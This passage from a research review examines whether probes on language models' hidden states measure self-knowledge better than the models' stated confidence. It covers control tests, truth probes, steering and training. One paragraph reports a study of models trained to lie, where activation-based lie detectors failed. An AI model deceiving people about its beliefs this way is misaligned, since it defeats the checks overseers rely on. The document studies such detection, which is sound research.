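Another result from Gekhman and colleagues supports this explanation. When the probe chose among the 1,000 answers a model had given to each question, it was right on 23.7% of questions on average. The most common answer was right on 22.0%, so the probe's lead was almost as small as in the data of Xi and colleagues. When the researchers added the correct answer to lists that lacked it, the probe was right on 32.0%. Much of the probe's large internal advantage appears to involve answers that the models hardly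 ever give.

Such answers have little bearing on the second margin. When a person asks a model a question and then asks how sure it is, the model states its confidence in the answer it gave. A better answer that the hidden states contain but the model never gives is hidden knowledge in the sense of Gekhman and colleagues, but it does not make the stated confidence a less accurate report of how often the model succeeds.

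### The missing curve

None of these papers plots the accuracy of the probe and of stated confidence against a question's distance from the boundary. Xi and colleagues based their groups on stated confidence, *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* kept only questions at one distance, and Gekhman and colleagues measured ranking. Measuring the second margin directly would require such a plot.

To make this comparison, a researcher would first find each question's pass rate from many attempts. In a new attempt, they would take one probe reading and ask the model once for its confidence. They would then rescale both with curves fitted on other questions from the same collection to remove any shift. Finally, for each narrow band of pass rates, they would count how often the probe reading and the stated confidence each fall on the correct side of the boundary.

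Close to the boundary, the probe and stated confidence would each be right about half the time, and both should improve with distance. Each reaches 95% accuracy at some distance from the boundary, and the second margin is the distance for stated confidence minus the distance for the probe. The researcher would have to measure the two sides of the boundary separately, because a model that reports confidence of 90 or more for most questions may have a different margin for questions it knows than for questions it does not.

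The main obstacle is the number of attempts needed. When the pass rate is near 0.5, ten attempts give a margin of error of about ±0.31 at the 95% level, almost as wide as the margin estimated above for the probe. Narrowing it to ±0.05 takes about 385 attempts. The 1,000 graded answers per question that Gekhman and colleagues collected would narrow it to about ±0.03, but their data lack the models' stated confidence. The comparison would also need easier questions, because their models never produced a right answer to 56% of the ones they used.

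## Controls: what a probe's accuracy shows

In Xi and colleagues' data, the margin for error was about 0.38 for Qwen's probe and about 0.52 for its stated confidence. But only the probe had learned from graded answers, so its narrower margin may come from the graders' knowledge of which answers were right rather than from the model's own knowledge. If so, the model never had the more exact estimate, and the difference of 0.14 isn't accuracy it lost by putting self-knowledge into words.

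### Having information and using it

On one view, the model has any information that a linear probe finds in it. The probe computes a weighted sum, which is also the basic operation of every layer, so the next layer could extract the same information in a single step.

A probe's accuracy can overstate what the model knows. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that if a hidden state preserves the whole input, a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from it. So if the hidden state preserves the wording of a question, a probe trained on enough graded answers can learn which kinds of question the model gets right. Similarly, a doctor who has seen thousands of labeled blood samples can detect a disease from a patient's blood even though the patient does not know about it.

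On the opposite view, a signal counts as self-knowledge only if the model uses it. Researchers can test this by changing only the signal. If the model uses a signal of knowledge, lowering it should make the model decline to answer more often or state less confidence, and should affect unrelated output less. A test that finds no effect is harder to interpret, because a network may hold the same information in several places. *Refit the Probe* (2026) warns in its subtitle that removing a single direction from the hidden states does not test whether that information is necessary.

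Requiring actual use seems too strict, since people know their phone numbers even when they are not thinking about them. Williamson's notion of being in a position to know, which requires that no obstacle stand in the way, falls between the two views. A model would meet this standard if thinking longer or getting a better prompt brought the information into its report. Needing thousands of grades from outside first is an obstacle the model cannot remove by itself, so a model that has not been trained on such grades is not in a position to know what the probe reveals, although it may be able to learn it.

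Several controls help to separate what the model has from what the observer adds.

| Control | What researchers do | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Equal labels | Train stated confidence on the probe's graded answers | The probe wins only because it had training |
| Text-only baseline | Train a classifier on the words of the question or answer | The probe recognizes easy kinds of question |
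| Outside model | Train a different model to predict the same successes | The probe measures difficulty for any model |
| Shuffled labels | Refit the probe after mixing up the grades | The test setup leaks, or the probe fits noise |
| Control task | Give each word, name or position a random label | The probe memorizes features of the input |
| New domain | Test the probe elsewhere without refitting it | The signal exists only in one collection |

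### Equal access to graded answers

Xi and colleagues ran a test close to the first control. They trained Qwen's final confidence score on its graded answers to the same 10,000 TriviaQA questions they had used for the probe. The method, ConfTuner, adjusts a small set of added weights to improve the Brier score of the number the model writes. On new TriviaQA questions, the AUROC of stated confidence rose from 0.825 to 0.913, compared with 0.948 for the probe. On the other three collections, it rose from an average of 0.715 to 0.815, matching the probe's average. The probe remained better on those collections only in calibration, with an average ECE of 0.056 compared with 0.125 for stated confidence.

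We can redo the rough calculation of the margin with ConfTuner's Brier score of 0.100 on TriviaQA. The probe's score was 0.081, so the error of the trained reports as an estimate of the pass rate is

√(0.229² + 0.019) ≈ 0.27

and their margin is about 0.44. Equal training therefore removes more than half of the difference between 0.52 and 0.38. This is a single training run, and the figure rests on the same assumptions as the earlier margins, but it suggests that words can carry most of what the probe reads.

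It is less clear that the trained score expresses information the model could already access about itself. About 22% of ConfTuner's responses also mention a confidence in the reasoning before the answer. In 28% of those, the final score differs from the earlier number by more than 20 points, compared with 0.5% for the original model. In a typical case, the reasoning ends at "maybe around 60%" and the final score is 20. Training seems to have added a new readout for the final score, rather like a probe that writes its output as text, without changing how the model reasons about its confidence.

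An older experiment also gave several methods the same labels. Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, graded about 20,000 answers from LLaMA-2 and Mistral models, then used the grades to train a small neural network on the frozen hidden states and to fine-tune the models themselves. On multiple-choice questions, training a probe on the frozen states was enough to beat the untrained methods. On the same questions without the options, good results required fine-tuning, although a thousand graded answers were enough for that. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that probes on frozen states typically generalize poorly. However, their probe read only the last layer, and the probes of Xi and colleagues also did worse on new collections at that layer than in the middle of the network.

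Kapoor and colleagues also found that a capable model can learn to predict which answers another model gets right without access to that model's hidden states. This is a problem for the first view, because if another model given the same grades predicts a model's successes as well as a probe does, the probe has found nothing specific to the model it reads. Kadavath and colleagues had found that models predict their own successes somewhat better than each other's, so some of the signal may be specific to the model, but probably not most of it. Ghosh and colleagues' results also suggest this, since a bag-of-words classifier often matched their probes at the depth where the probes first became informative.

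### Shuffled labels and control tasks

The simplest check on the probe itself is to shuffle the grades at random. If the probe still predicts them, something is wrong with the test. *Refit the Probe* reports this check on small formal problems, such as tracking whether a count is odd or even. With shuffled labels, the probes for the odd-or-even problem stayed between 49.8% and 50.2% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. With the real labels, they reached at least 99.97%.

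Control tasks are harder to pass because their random labels follow a pattern. In one example, the real task is naming each word's part of speech. In the control version, every distinct word gets a random tag and keeps it wherever it occurs, so a probe can succeed only by recognizing the word and memorizing its tag. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. On the hidden states of ELMo, an early language network, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. Its success on the real task is much weaker evidence about ELMo, because it could learn almost any labeling. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best, since linear probes were slightly less accurate but more selective on ELMo's second layer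 than on its first.

The equivalent for a probe of knowledge would be to label each person, place or company at random as known or unknown. This control matters most when the same names appear in the training and test questions, since memorized labels don't help with new names.

Researchers can design a control to test for a specific shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which hidden states from a chain of reasoning will work when copied into another run. States from early positions in the chain succeed more often than those from late ones, so a probe could do well just by recognizing the position. One of the paper's controls shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. The real probes' AUROC was higher than this control's by an average of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in another.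 A similar control for a knowledge probe would shuffle the grades separately within questions about authors and questions about capitals, to test whether the probe does more than tell the two topics apart.

Some papers question selectivity as a measure of probes. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on a control task, only 19.8 points below its score on the real task. By this measure, it was the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests indicated the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels must come from the probe alone. Hidden states contain each word's identity, which may be all a probe needs to predict those labels.

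A probe with high selectivity may also fail to measure knowledge, although *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, treats high selectivity as a sign that the hidden state genuinely encodes the target property. Suppose a probe responds to how famous the subject of a question is. Models get more questions right about famous people, so this probe would predict correct answers. It would fail on shuffled labels and need not be good at memorizing random ones, so it would pass both controls.

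### Tests on new subjects

A probe that detects knowledge should also work on subjects it was not trained on. Xi and colleagues applied Qwen's TriviaQA probe, without refitting it, to MATH-500, a collection of 500 mathematics problems. The probe's ECE was 0.398, worse than the 0.045 for stated confidence, but its AUROC was much better, at 0.864 against 0.638.

Stated confidence had a low ECE because the problems were easy. Qwen got 94.4% of these answers right, so a model that states high confidence every time will look well calibrated. The Brier score of stated confidence was 0.052, and giving 0.944 to every answer would have scored 0.053. But the probe was poorly calibrated. If its readings were too low throughout the scale, they averaged about 0.55, and a cutoff of 0.5 would have rejected many problems that Qwen could solve. Rescaling could remove most of this shift, but it requires graded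 mathematics answers. The comparison covers the 70% of answers with a usable stated confidence, and only about 200 of those were wrong, so the AUROCs are fairly uncertain.

Probes for the truth of statements have a longer record of failed transfer. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested two of them on LLaMA 30b. One was Azaria and Mitchell's neural network. The other, by Collin Burns and colleagues, needs no labels because it looks for a direction in the hidden states that separates statements from their opposites. That method could have avoided the observer's advantage, but both methods failed to generalize in very basic ways. Azaria and Mitchell's network, for example, failed on statements containing the word "not".

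Levinstein and Herrmann also argue on conceptual grounds that such methods are unlikely to work, even if language models have beliefs. Truth often coincides with other properties of a sentence, such as being commonly believed, and a probe trained on true and false sentences may pick up one of those properties instead. In their summary, *Still no lie detector for LLMs*, they describe the arguments that models have no beliefs as resting on a philosophical mistake.

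Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, answered the first criticism with simpler statements and larger models. In LLaMA-2 models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, true and false statements formed visibly separate groups. Probes trained on comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" classified translations from Spanish as true or false with more than 95% accuracy. They also tested whether the probes were only detecting likely text. Probes trained on text with likely and unlikely endings were poor at identifying true statements, and did worse than chance on some datasets where true statements were improbable. For example, the likeliest country to follow "The city of Paris is not in" is "France", which makes the statement false.

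They then tested whether the model uses the direction a probe finds. They gave a model a false statement, added the probe's direction to its hidden states, and measured how far its output moved toward calling the statement true. They scored the effect on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model treated false statements just like true ones. In the 13-billion-parameter model, a direction from ordinary logistic regression on statements about cities scored 0.13, while a direction running from the average false statement to the average true one scored 0.77. Yet the two kinds of probe had very similar accuracy on the test statements. A probe's accuracy therefore doesn't show how much the model relies on the direction the probe found.

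A direction's effect on the output does not show what the direction represents, either. Applying the same averaging method to the likely and unlikely endings gave a direction that scored 0.70, although the training text had nothing to do with truth. Marks and Tegmark suggest this happened because likely statements in the test set were nearly always true. They also acknowledge that they cannot separate truth from common belief using their simple, uncontroversial statements.

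Further training of the model can also make a probe less accurate. *Did you lie?* tested lie detectors on 13 reasoning models that had been trained for the study to state the opposite of what they believed. Detectors worked better on more capable models when a prompt told the models to lie, but every detector that used activations or token probabilities did much worse when the lying came from training.

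### Recall and truth

A probe can pass many of these tests and still measure only whether the model is recalling something, not whether what it recalls is right. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, looked for this by dividing false answers into two kinds. In the first kind, a model may complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" because it strongly associates Obama with Chicago. In the second, it may be asked about an obscure person and produce a city with no particular connection to the name.

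To tell these apart, Cheang and colleagues stopped the model from attending to the name and measured how much its predictions changed. They counted an error as built on an association if the change was larger than the average for right answers. Of 12,293 answers from LLaMA-3-8B, 3,506 were right, 1,406 were errors built on associations, and 7,381 were other errors. They then trained detectors to separate right answers from each kind of error, using equal numbers of right answers and errors. The table gives the AUROC for LLaMA.

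| Signal | Errors built on associations | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention from the last token to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Hidden state at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Page views of the subject on Wikipedia | 0.48 | 0.87 |

Page views, in the last row, use nothing from inside the model, but they detect the second kind of error almost as well as the hidden states do, because those errors mostly concern obscure subjects. Such errors made up 94% of answers about the least popular subjects and 34% of answers about the most popular. On errors built on associations, page views and token probabilities were no better than guessing, while the probe on the last token reached 0.69. The hidden states therefore hold a little information about truth beyond what a subject's popularity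 and the token probabilities provide.

The contrast between the columns comes partly from the definitions. Cheang and colleagues sorted errors by how closely the model's internal processing resembled that for right answers, so the errors that resembled right answers most are predictably hard to detect from internal signals. However, the overlap appeared not only in the attention they used for sorting, but also in the size of the hidden states at the name and in how the states at the last token spread out.

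Training a model to refuse ran into the same difficulty. After training on 1,000 examples of the second kind of error, LLaMA refused 82% of new ones, compared with 33% when it was trained and tested on errors built on associations. A model that has trouble learning from its own hidden states when to refuse would probably also have trouble learning when to state low confidence. But Cheang and colleagues did not test stated confidence, so their results show a weakness in the probe and leave open whether verbal reports are any worse on these errors.

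### Two sources for the same reading

A probe's signal may also come from different places for facts the model knows and facts it doesn't. In *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 12 models to detect false answers. They then blocked the flow of information from the key words of the question, such as "South Carolina" and "capital", to everything after them. Some of the probes' verdicts flipped, and others hardly changed. Luo and colleagues call the first group question-anchored and the second answer-anchored.

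Two further tests supported the division. When the researchers replaced the key words in a question with those of another question, the probe's verdicts flipped much more often in the question-anchored group. When they removed the question and ran the model on its answer alone, the probe's readings for the answer-anchored group stayed nearly the same. The readings in that group seem to depend only on the text of the answer.

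Question-anchored answers were right more often and concerned better-known subjects. Luo and colleagues conclude that the probe relies mostly on the link between question and answer when the model has the relevant knowledge, and on patterns in the answer when it doesn't. Part of this result might come from how they formed the groups. If blocking the question usually pushes the probe toward "false", a verdict that was already "false" will usually stay the same, and wrong answers will tend to end up in the answer-anchored group whatever their source.

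If the conclusion holds, a probe's reading near the boundary mixes two signals, and their proportions change where the margin matters most. A single σ₁ would then be too simple a description of the error in the internal signal. The answer-anchored signal is also weaker evidence of self-knowledge, because anyone who reads the answer has the same text. A fair comparison therefore needs two baselines, one given only the question and one given only the answer.

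Luo and colleagues also trained a classifier to tell from the hidden states which source was in use. It reached an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.93 on three models, which they take as a sign that the models are aware of the difference. But this evidence also comes from a trained probe, so it again raises the question of whether the knowledge was the model's or came from training the probe. The classifier was still useful to the observer, since using it to weight two specialized probes raised the AUROC for Llama-3-8B from 0.887 to 0.921 on PopQA, a set of questions about subjects of varying fame.

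### Errors far from the boundary

A margin for error protects a reader only if mistakes become rarer farther from the boundary, and some mistakes don't. In Xi and colleagues' multiple-choice test, Qwen gave the same wrong answer to certain questions in all four orders of the options. Only 4.4% of its attempts at these questions were right, far below a boundary set at a pass rate of 0.5, but the probe's average reading was 0.67 and Qwen's stated confidence averaged 0.89.

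Both averages are higher than on the questions where Qwen's answer changed with the order, although Qwen got far more of those questions right. Rescaling cannot reverse that ranking, and a wider margin would not help. On these questions the two readings seem to follow how stable the answer is, so a stable wrong answer looks much like knowledge. This fits the results of Cheang and colleagues, although they studied different models and errors in a different format.

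A high reading may correctly measure the model's internal confidence, but the model knows an answer only if the answer is true, which depends on the world outside the network. Neither the probe nor the self-report can detect a mistake that leaves no trace in the hidden states. The probe was about 0.2 closer to the pass rate than the self-report was, so it may detect a faint trace of the model's mistakes.

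### A third class and a second boundary

A model's pass rate is near zero both when it has no answer and when it has a wrong one, but these appear to be different internal states. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) makes a related distinction for statements. A model holds a statement true if what it learned in training supports the statement strongly enough, and false if what it learned supports the negation strongly enough. If neither has enough support, the statement is neither true nor false for that model.

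Most truth probes have no category for statements that the model can't know to be true or false. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested 16 models on statements about cities, medicines and word meanings, including some with invented names, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." Probes trained only on true and false statements often confidently labeled the statements with invented names true or false, even after the researchers added a way to abstain. In some settings these probes did worse than asking the model to choose among the classes, although models asked directly tended to overuse one label.

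A probe learns from labels that reflect what people know, which may not match what the model knows. "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, but a model that never came across Bissau in training does not know that. A probe reading of 0.5 is also ambiguous, since either the model is undecided or the probe cannot separate true statements from false ones.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad instead train three linear probes, one for each class against the other two, and combine their scores. Their method also searches for the tokens that carry the signal rather than always reading the last one. It transferred to new subjects better than the other methods they compared. To test whether the model uses the signal, they pushed its hidden states along the "true" direction and compared the effect on the correct word with the effect on a random word. The extra effect on the correct word was 0.44 standard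 deviations for their method, 0.41 for an older method that transferred poorly to new subjects, and 0.16 for a simple difference of averages.

With three classes, a single boundary between true and false gives way to two, one between true and neither and one between neither and false. Each has its own margin, and the margins can use up all the space between them. Suppose the classes lie along one line and the errors are those of the worked example in the two-stage model. A statement in the middle of the "neither" region is misread if the error is larger than half the region's width in either direction. For a 95% chance of a correct reading, the region has to be at least

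2 × 1.96 × σ

wide, where σ is the standard deviation of the total error. That is 3.92 for the internal signal, with σ = 1, and 5.54 for the report, with σ = √2. If the region is 5 units wide, a reader of the signal can dependably identify some statements about which the model has no view, while a reader of the report cannot identify any. A second margin could thus hide a whole class of cases, even if it does little harm to the clearly true and clearly false ones.

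The classes probably do not lie along one line, though. If they did, the directions for "true" and "false" would be exact opposites, and in these models they were not. On a measure that gives 1 for directions on a single line and 2 for directions at right angles, the best probes scored 1.93. A statement then has two coordinates, its support and the support for its negation, and its distance from one boundary is a poor predictor of its distance from the other.

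The invented names are a weak point in this evidence. A probe might detect the odd spelling of "Staakess" rather than the model's lack of knowledge about the place. A text-only baseline or tests with real but obscure towns would help rule this out. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that their invented statements need further validation as stand-ins for real gaps in knowledge.

For questions, the corresponding states are knowing the answer, having no answer and having a settled wrong answer. The results of Cheang and colleagues suggest that probes are good at distinguishing knowing the answer from having none, but poor at distinguishing it from having a settled wrong one. If so, a margin of error averaged over both kinds of failure would depend on how many of the test questions the model had settled wrong answers to. Researchers comparing a probe with stated confidence would have to measure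 the margin separately for each kind.

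## Experiments on where the stated number comes from

When a model's stated confidence does worse than a probe, the stated number may be a noisy copy of the signal that the probe reads, or it may accurately reflect something else, such as how likely the model is to keep its answer. To find out which, researchers have traced how the network produces the number, altered it partway through the computation, and trained models to report a different one.

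### From the answer to the number

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* examines how Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, produces its confidence rating. The model reads a trivia question with its own short answer, then instructions for rating its confidence, and finally a colon, after which it writes the rating. It might compute its confidence only at that colon, from the question and answer, or it might do so while processing the answer and store the result until it needs to write the rating.

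Changing the hidden state at the line break directly after the answer can distinguish these two possibilities. That state depends only on the text up to that point, so it contains no information that a request for confidence will follow. If changing it systematically changes the rating, the model computed a confidence signal before the request.

The paper first used steering, which adds a chosen vector to the hidden states while the model runs. The vector was the average state on high-confidence questions minus the average state on low-confidence ones. Adding it at the line break raised the stated confidence, and subtracting it lowered it, most strongly at layers 21 to 25. Steering at the colon worked best at layers 30 to 35, and steering at the token right after the line break had no effect.

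The researchers tested whether the hidden state at the line break holds confidence and not just a record of the answer. When they replaced this state on a high-confidence question with the one from a low-confidence question, the rating fell, although the question and answer stayed the same. Swapping states between two high-confidence questions had much less effect.

They then cut connections between tokens. In a version with a short prompt and a scale from 0 to 9, preventing the colon from drawing on the line break changed about 21% of ratings. Preventing it from drawing on the question and the answer changed about 10%, no more than a control cut did, so the model doesn't seem to assess the answer afresh when it writes the number. But most ratings stayed the same after either cut, so the line break is not the only route for this information. With the longer original prompt, cutting the connection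 between the colon and the line break had no effect, perhaps because the information also travels through the hundred or more tokens in between.

These results support the basic structure of the two-stage model and count against the idea, borrowed from Gareth Evans, that a language model asked about its confidence simply works through the question again. The same pattern appeared in Qwen2.5-7B and, with some differences, in Magistral Small, a model that reasons before it answers.

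The stored signal contains more than the probability of the answer's words. Six measures based on token probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the hidden state at the line break explained 38%. Steering at the token just before the answer, where the network produces the answer's first word, did not change the stated confidence. Probes could also predict correctness and confidence from places where steering had no effect.

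These experiments don't establish what the stored signal represents. Either a signal of correctness or a signal of readiness to commit to an answer could form at the line break and be stored there for use at the colon.

### Confidence and the choice to commit

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested what a model's stated confidence predicts. The model first answered a question and, in a separate step, rated its confidence. Later, it saw its answer again and chose whether to show it to an imaginary user or say "I don't know". The first stage did not mention this choice. Kumaran then calculated two AUROCs for the same ratings, one for predicting the choice and one for predicting whether the answer was right.

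Stated confidence predicted the choice better than it predicted correctness. Its AUROC was higher for the choice by an average of 0.16 over 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and rating scale. Four of the eight models reasoned before answering, and for these the difference was positive in 15 of 16 combinations. The probability that a model gave to its chosen option, rescaled to match its accuracy, showed no such difference. In the models that did not reason first, the average difference for this probability was 0.015 (95% interval −0.04 to 0.07).

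This kind of difference could arise even if stated confidence were only a noisy copy of a correctness signal. If a model withholds its answer whenever its confidence is below 70, its confidence perfectly predicts the choice to answer or withhold, with an AUROC of 1, however badly it predicts correctness. To address this, Kumaran used a linear fit to remove the part of stated confidence that the option's probability could predict. That probability was the best single predictor of correctness in the models that did not reason first. The remainder still predicted the choice in all eight combinations of these models and question sets, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but its median AUROC for correctness was 0.49, about the same as guessing.

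The paper concludes that stated confidence contains a separate component for commitment, because noise should predict neither outcome. That inference is doubtful, because if a model withholds its answer whenever a noisy confidence falls below a cutoff, the noise helps determine when it withholds and so predicts that choice too.

The result does support a narrower conclusion that matters for the second margin: some of the error in stated confidence must come from how the model processes the question and its answer. The part of stated confidence unrelated to correctness also shows up in a choice the model makes in a separate run, which shares that processing. Noise that entered only while the model was turning its internal state into a number would not show up there.

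Kumaran also probed Gemma 4 31B's hidden states from just after the answer, before the model had seen the request to commit or abstain. A linear probe predicted the later choice with an AUROC of 0.94, while a second probe predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.66. At the end of the question, before the model had answered, the AUROCs were 0.68 for the choice and 0.53 for correctness. The first probe's readings fell into two clusters, and the smaller held 15.7% of the questions, close to the 15.3% on which the model later abstained.

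A large difference between 0.94 and 0.66 was to be expected, so it is weaker evidence that this state is about commitment than it may seem. The network computes the choice itself, so its hidden states should contain most of what determines it, while whether the answer is right also depends on the world. The correctness probe did about as well as a combination of two kinds of stated confidence and the option's probability, so on these questions it provided little information beyond the model's outputs.

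Steering gives better evidence that the state affects behavior. Kumaran took the direction separating high from low stated confidence in Gemma 4 and removed the part it shared with the corresponding direction for the option's probability. Pushing the hidden states toward low confidence along the remaining direction made the model abstain more often. Pushing them toward high confidence had a smaller effect, probably because the model already rarely abstained.

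An earlier experiment by Kumaran and colleagues supported the same conclusion. In all four models they analyzed, stated confidence helped predict passing even after they accounted for the option's probability, although it was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. When they steered Gemma 3 27B toward higher confidence, it passed less often. However, they built the steering direction from two groups of questions that differed in the average probability of the option to pass (0.12 and 0.27), so an effect on passing is unsurprising.

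A probe can also measure something other than what it was trained to detect. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, trained a linear probe on whether a model's first answer to a question was right, then applied it unchanged to later turns of the conversation. For Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's reading rose when the model switched to the right answer, but it also rose on 79 of 80 questions where the model repeated a wrong one. The probe seemed to track whether the model would keep an answer. Stated confidence fell as the same conversations went on, even when accuracy was flat or rising. The probe result held on new questions for Qwen2.5-7B and had some support from Llama-3-8B, but did not hold for four other models.

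### Separate directions for accuracy and confidence

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, found that a probe for accuracy and a probe for stated confidence read the hidden state in different ways. If stated confidence were a noisy copy of the accuracy signal, the two probes might be expected to read it similarly. They studied models with 7 to 8 billion parameters from three families, on mathematics, trivia, academic knowledge and common misconceptions.

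The accuracy probe predicted how often the model would answer a question correctly in 50 attempts, using the hidden state at the end of a prompt that asked only for an answer. The confidence probe predicted the number the model gave when asked only how sure it was that it could answer. On new questions in Qwen2.5-7B, the accuracy probe explained 55% of the variation in accuracy (R² = 0.55), and the confidence probe explained 85% of the variation in stated confidence (R² = 0.85).

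They then compared the two lists of weights by their cosine, which is 1 if the lists point in the same direction, 0 if perpendicular and −1 if opposite. The cosine stayed below 0.04 at every layer. Miao and Ungar infer that the model probably keeps its chance of being right and the confidence it will state in separate parts of its hidden state, which would mean that stated confidence is not a noisy copy of the accuracy signal.

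They also compared directions calculated more simply. The confidence direction was the average state on high-confidence questions minus the average on low-confidence ones, and the accuracy direction was the average state on questions the model got right minus the average on those it got wrong. When the model only rated its confidence, the cosine between the two directions rose to 0.26 at layer 21. When it was asked to rate its confidence and solve the problem in the same prompt, the cosine fell as low as −0.63, at layer 15, which means the two directions were largely opposite there.

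Miao and Ungar call this reasoning contamination and suggest that the model mistakes the effort of solving a hard problem for confidence. That explanation is hard to accept because their prompt puts the rating before the solution, and they took the hidden states at the end of the prompt, before the model had written either. The change must therefore come from the request itself or from what the network does in response to it. The effect is also not universal. The models of Xi and colleagues reason and rate in one response too, and Qwen3-14B's stated confidence still ranked right answers above wrong ones fairly well.

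### Perpendicular weights can give correlated readings

Perpendicular weights do not always mean separate signals. For example, if a hidden state has only two numbers, *h*₁ and *h*₂, an accuracy probe with weights (1, 0) reads *h*₁ and a confidence probe with weights (0, 1) reads *h*₂. The weights are perpendicular, so their cosine is 0.

Now suppose that each number has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across questions, and that the two have a correlation of 0.8. The probes' readings then also have a correlation of 0.8. Someone who knew only the confidence reading could predict 64% of the variation in the accuracy reading. In general, for weights *w* and *v*,

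correlation = *w*ᵀΣ*v* / √(*w*ᵀΣ*w* · *v*ᵀΣ*v*)

where Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the numbers in the hidden state vary together. The cosine has the same form without Σ. The two agree for every pair of weights only if all the numbers vary equally and independently, which is not how hidden states behave.

Two readings can also be uncorrelated when the cosine between their weights suggests that they conflict. With the same hidden states, the weights (1, 0) and (−0.8, 1) have a cosine of −0.62, but their readings have a correlation of zero. We therefore can't tell from the cosine alone whether two readings agree, conflict or are unrelated.

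Directions based on average states can be similar even when the weights are not. In the example, questions with a high *h*₂ also tend to have a high *h*₁, so the average states for high and low confidence differ along (0.8, 1). The corresponding direction for accuracy is (1, 0.8). The cosine between these directions is 0.98, while the cosine between the two readings' weights was 0. This may explain why Miao and Ungar found almost no overlap between the weights but a cosine of 0.26 between the directions based on averages.

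A hidden state in Qwen2.5-7B contains 3,584 numbers, and two random directions in a space of that size usually have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero. A cosine below 0.04 is therefore close to what chance alone would give, and is weak evidence about the readings.

Testing for overlap requires comparing the readings on actual questions, which Miao and Ungar do in an appendix. They found several directions that predict accuracy and several that predict stated confidence, then searched for the pair of weighted sums, one from each set, with the strongest correlation. This correlation peaked at 0.40 and was between 0.23 and 0.36 at most layers. The two sums therefore shared at most 16% of their variation at any layer.

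They also deleted the directions for one quantity and tried to predict the other. The confidence probe kept 96% to 99% of its R² without the accuracy directions, and the accuracy probe kept 72% to 96% without the confidence directions. This test, rather than the cosine, supports their conclusion for these models. The figures may somewhat understate the overlap, because noise in a probe lowers its correlation with anything else, and the accuracy directions in this test explained at most about a third of the variation in accuracy.

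The overlap is larger in Qwen3-14B. Xi and colleagues trained a version of it to reproduce the original model's stated confidence. Averaged by question, the trained version's confidence ratings correlated with the probe's readings at 0.77 on TriviaQA, 0.66 on EntityQuestions, 0.53 on NQ-open and 0.47 on SimpleQA-Verified. Stated confidence and the probe therefore share a good deal of information in that model, but less on harder and less familiar questions. Miao and Ungar's small models also rated their confidence before answering, so they had less information to base the rating on.

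### Steering the number toward the probe

If the hidden states hold a better estimate than the number the model gives, one remedy is to push the number toward that estimate. Miao and Ungar first checked that they could move the number. They built a steering vector from prompts that told the model to be more or less confident, comparing only states for the same question so that difficulty would not affect the result. On mathematics problems, Mistral-7B's average confidence was 65 without steering, 23 with strong negative steering, and 99 with strong positive steering.

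The correction first uses the accuracy probe to predict the pass rate from the hidden state before the model answers. A curve fitted on other questions then gives the steering strength that should, on average, make the stated confidence match that prediction, and the model states its confidence under that much steering. The model solves the problem in a separate run without steering, because steering its confidence while it was solving a problem made it less accurate. The table shows the results on mathematics, and its last two columns give the average distance between stated confidence and pass rate.

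| Model | ECE, unsteered | ECE, steered | Distance, unsteered | Distance, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.149 | 0.037 | 0.202 | 0.105 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.351 | 0.033 | 0.400 | 0.093 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.360 | 0.107 | 0.369 | 0.118 |

Steering halved the distance in one model and cut it by more than two-thirds in the others. But the steered figures are averages over 50 reports per question, and averaging removes much of the noise in a single report.

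The method shows that a model's stated number can be a fairly exact estimate of the pass rate, but not that the model can find this estimate by itself. The estimate comes from the probe, which was trained on graded answers, and the steering only makes the model write it down. Anyone who can steer the model could print the probe's estimate directly.

### Training models to report the probe's reading

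Xi and colleagues trained the model to give the probe's reading without help at test time. They had Qwen3-14B answer 15,000 trivia questions 20 times each, scored every answer with the probe, and replaced the model's stated confidence with that score, including wherever the written reasoning mentioned a confidence. A second model then rejected any response whose tone no longer fitted the number, such as one with "definitely true" next to a 35. Finally, they trained Qwen3-14B-Base, the version of the model before instruction and reasoning training, on 10,000 of the edited responses.

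The table compares the result with other training labels. "New collections" gives the average for EntityQuestions, NQ-open and SimpleQA-Verified.

| Source of the number | TriviaQA, ECE | TriviaQA, AUROC | New collections, ECE | New collections, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original stated confidence | 0.178 | 0.825 | 0.542 | 0.715 |
| Trained on responses with the original numbers | 0.159 | 0.814 | 0.522 | 0.723 |
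| Trained on pass rates | 0.093 | 0.878 | 0.227 | 0.747 |
| Trained on probe scores | 0.024 | 0.928 | 0.113 | 0.783 |
| The probe itself | 0.014 | 0.948 | 0.062 | 0.795 |

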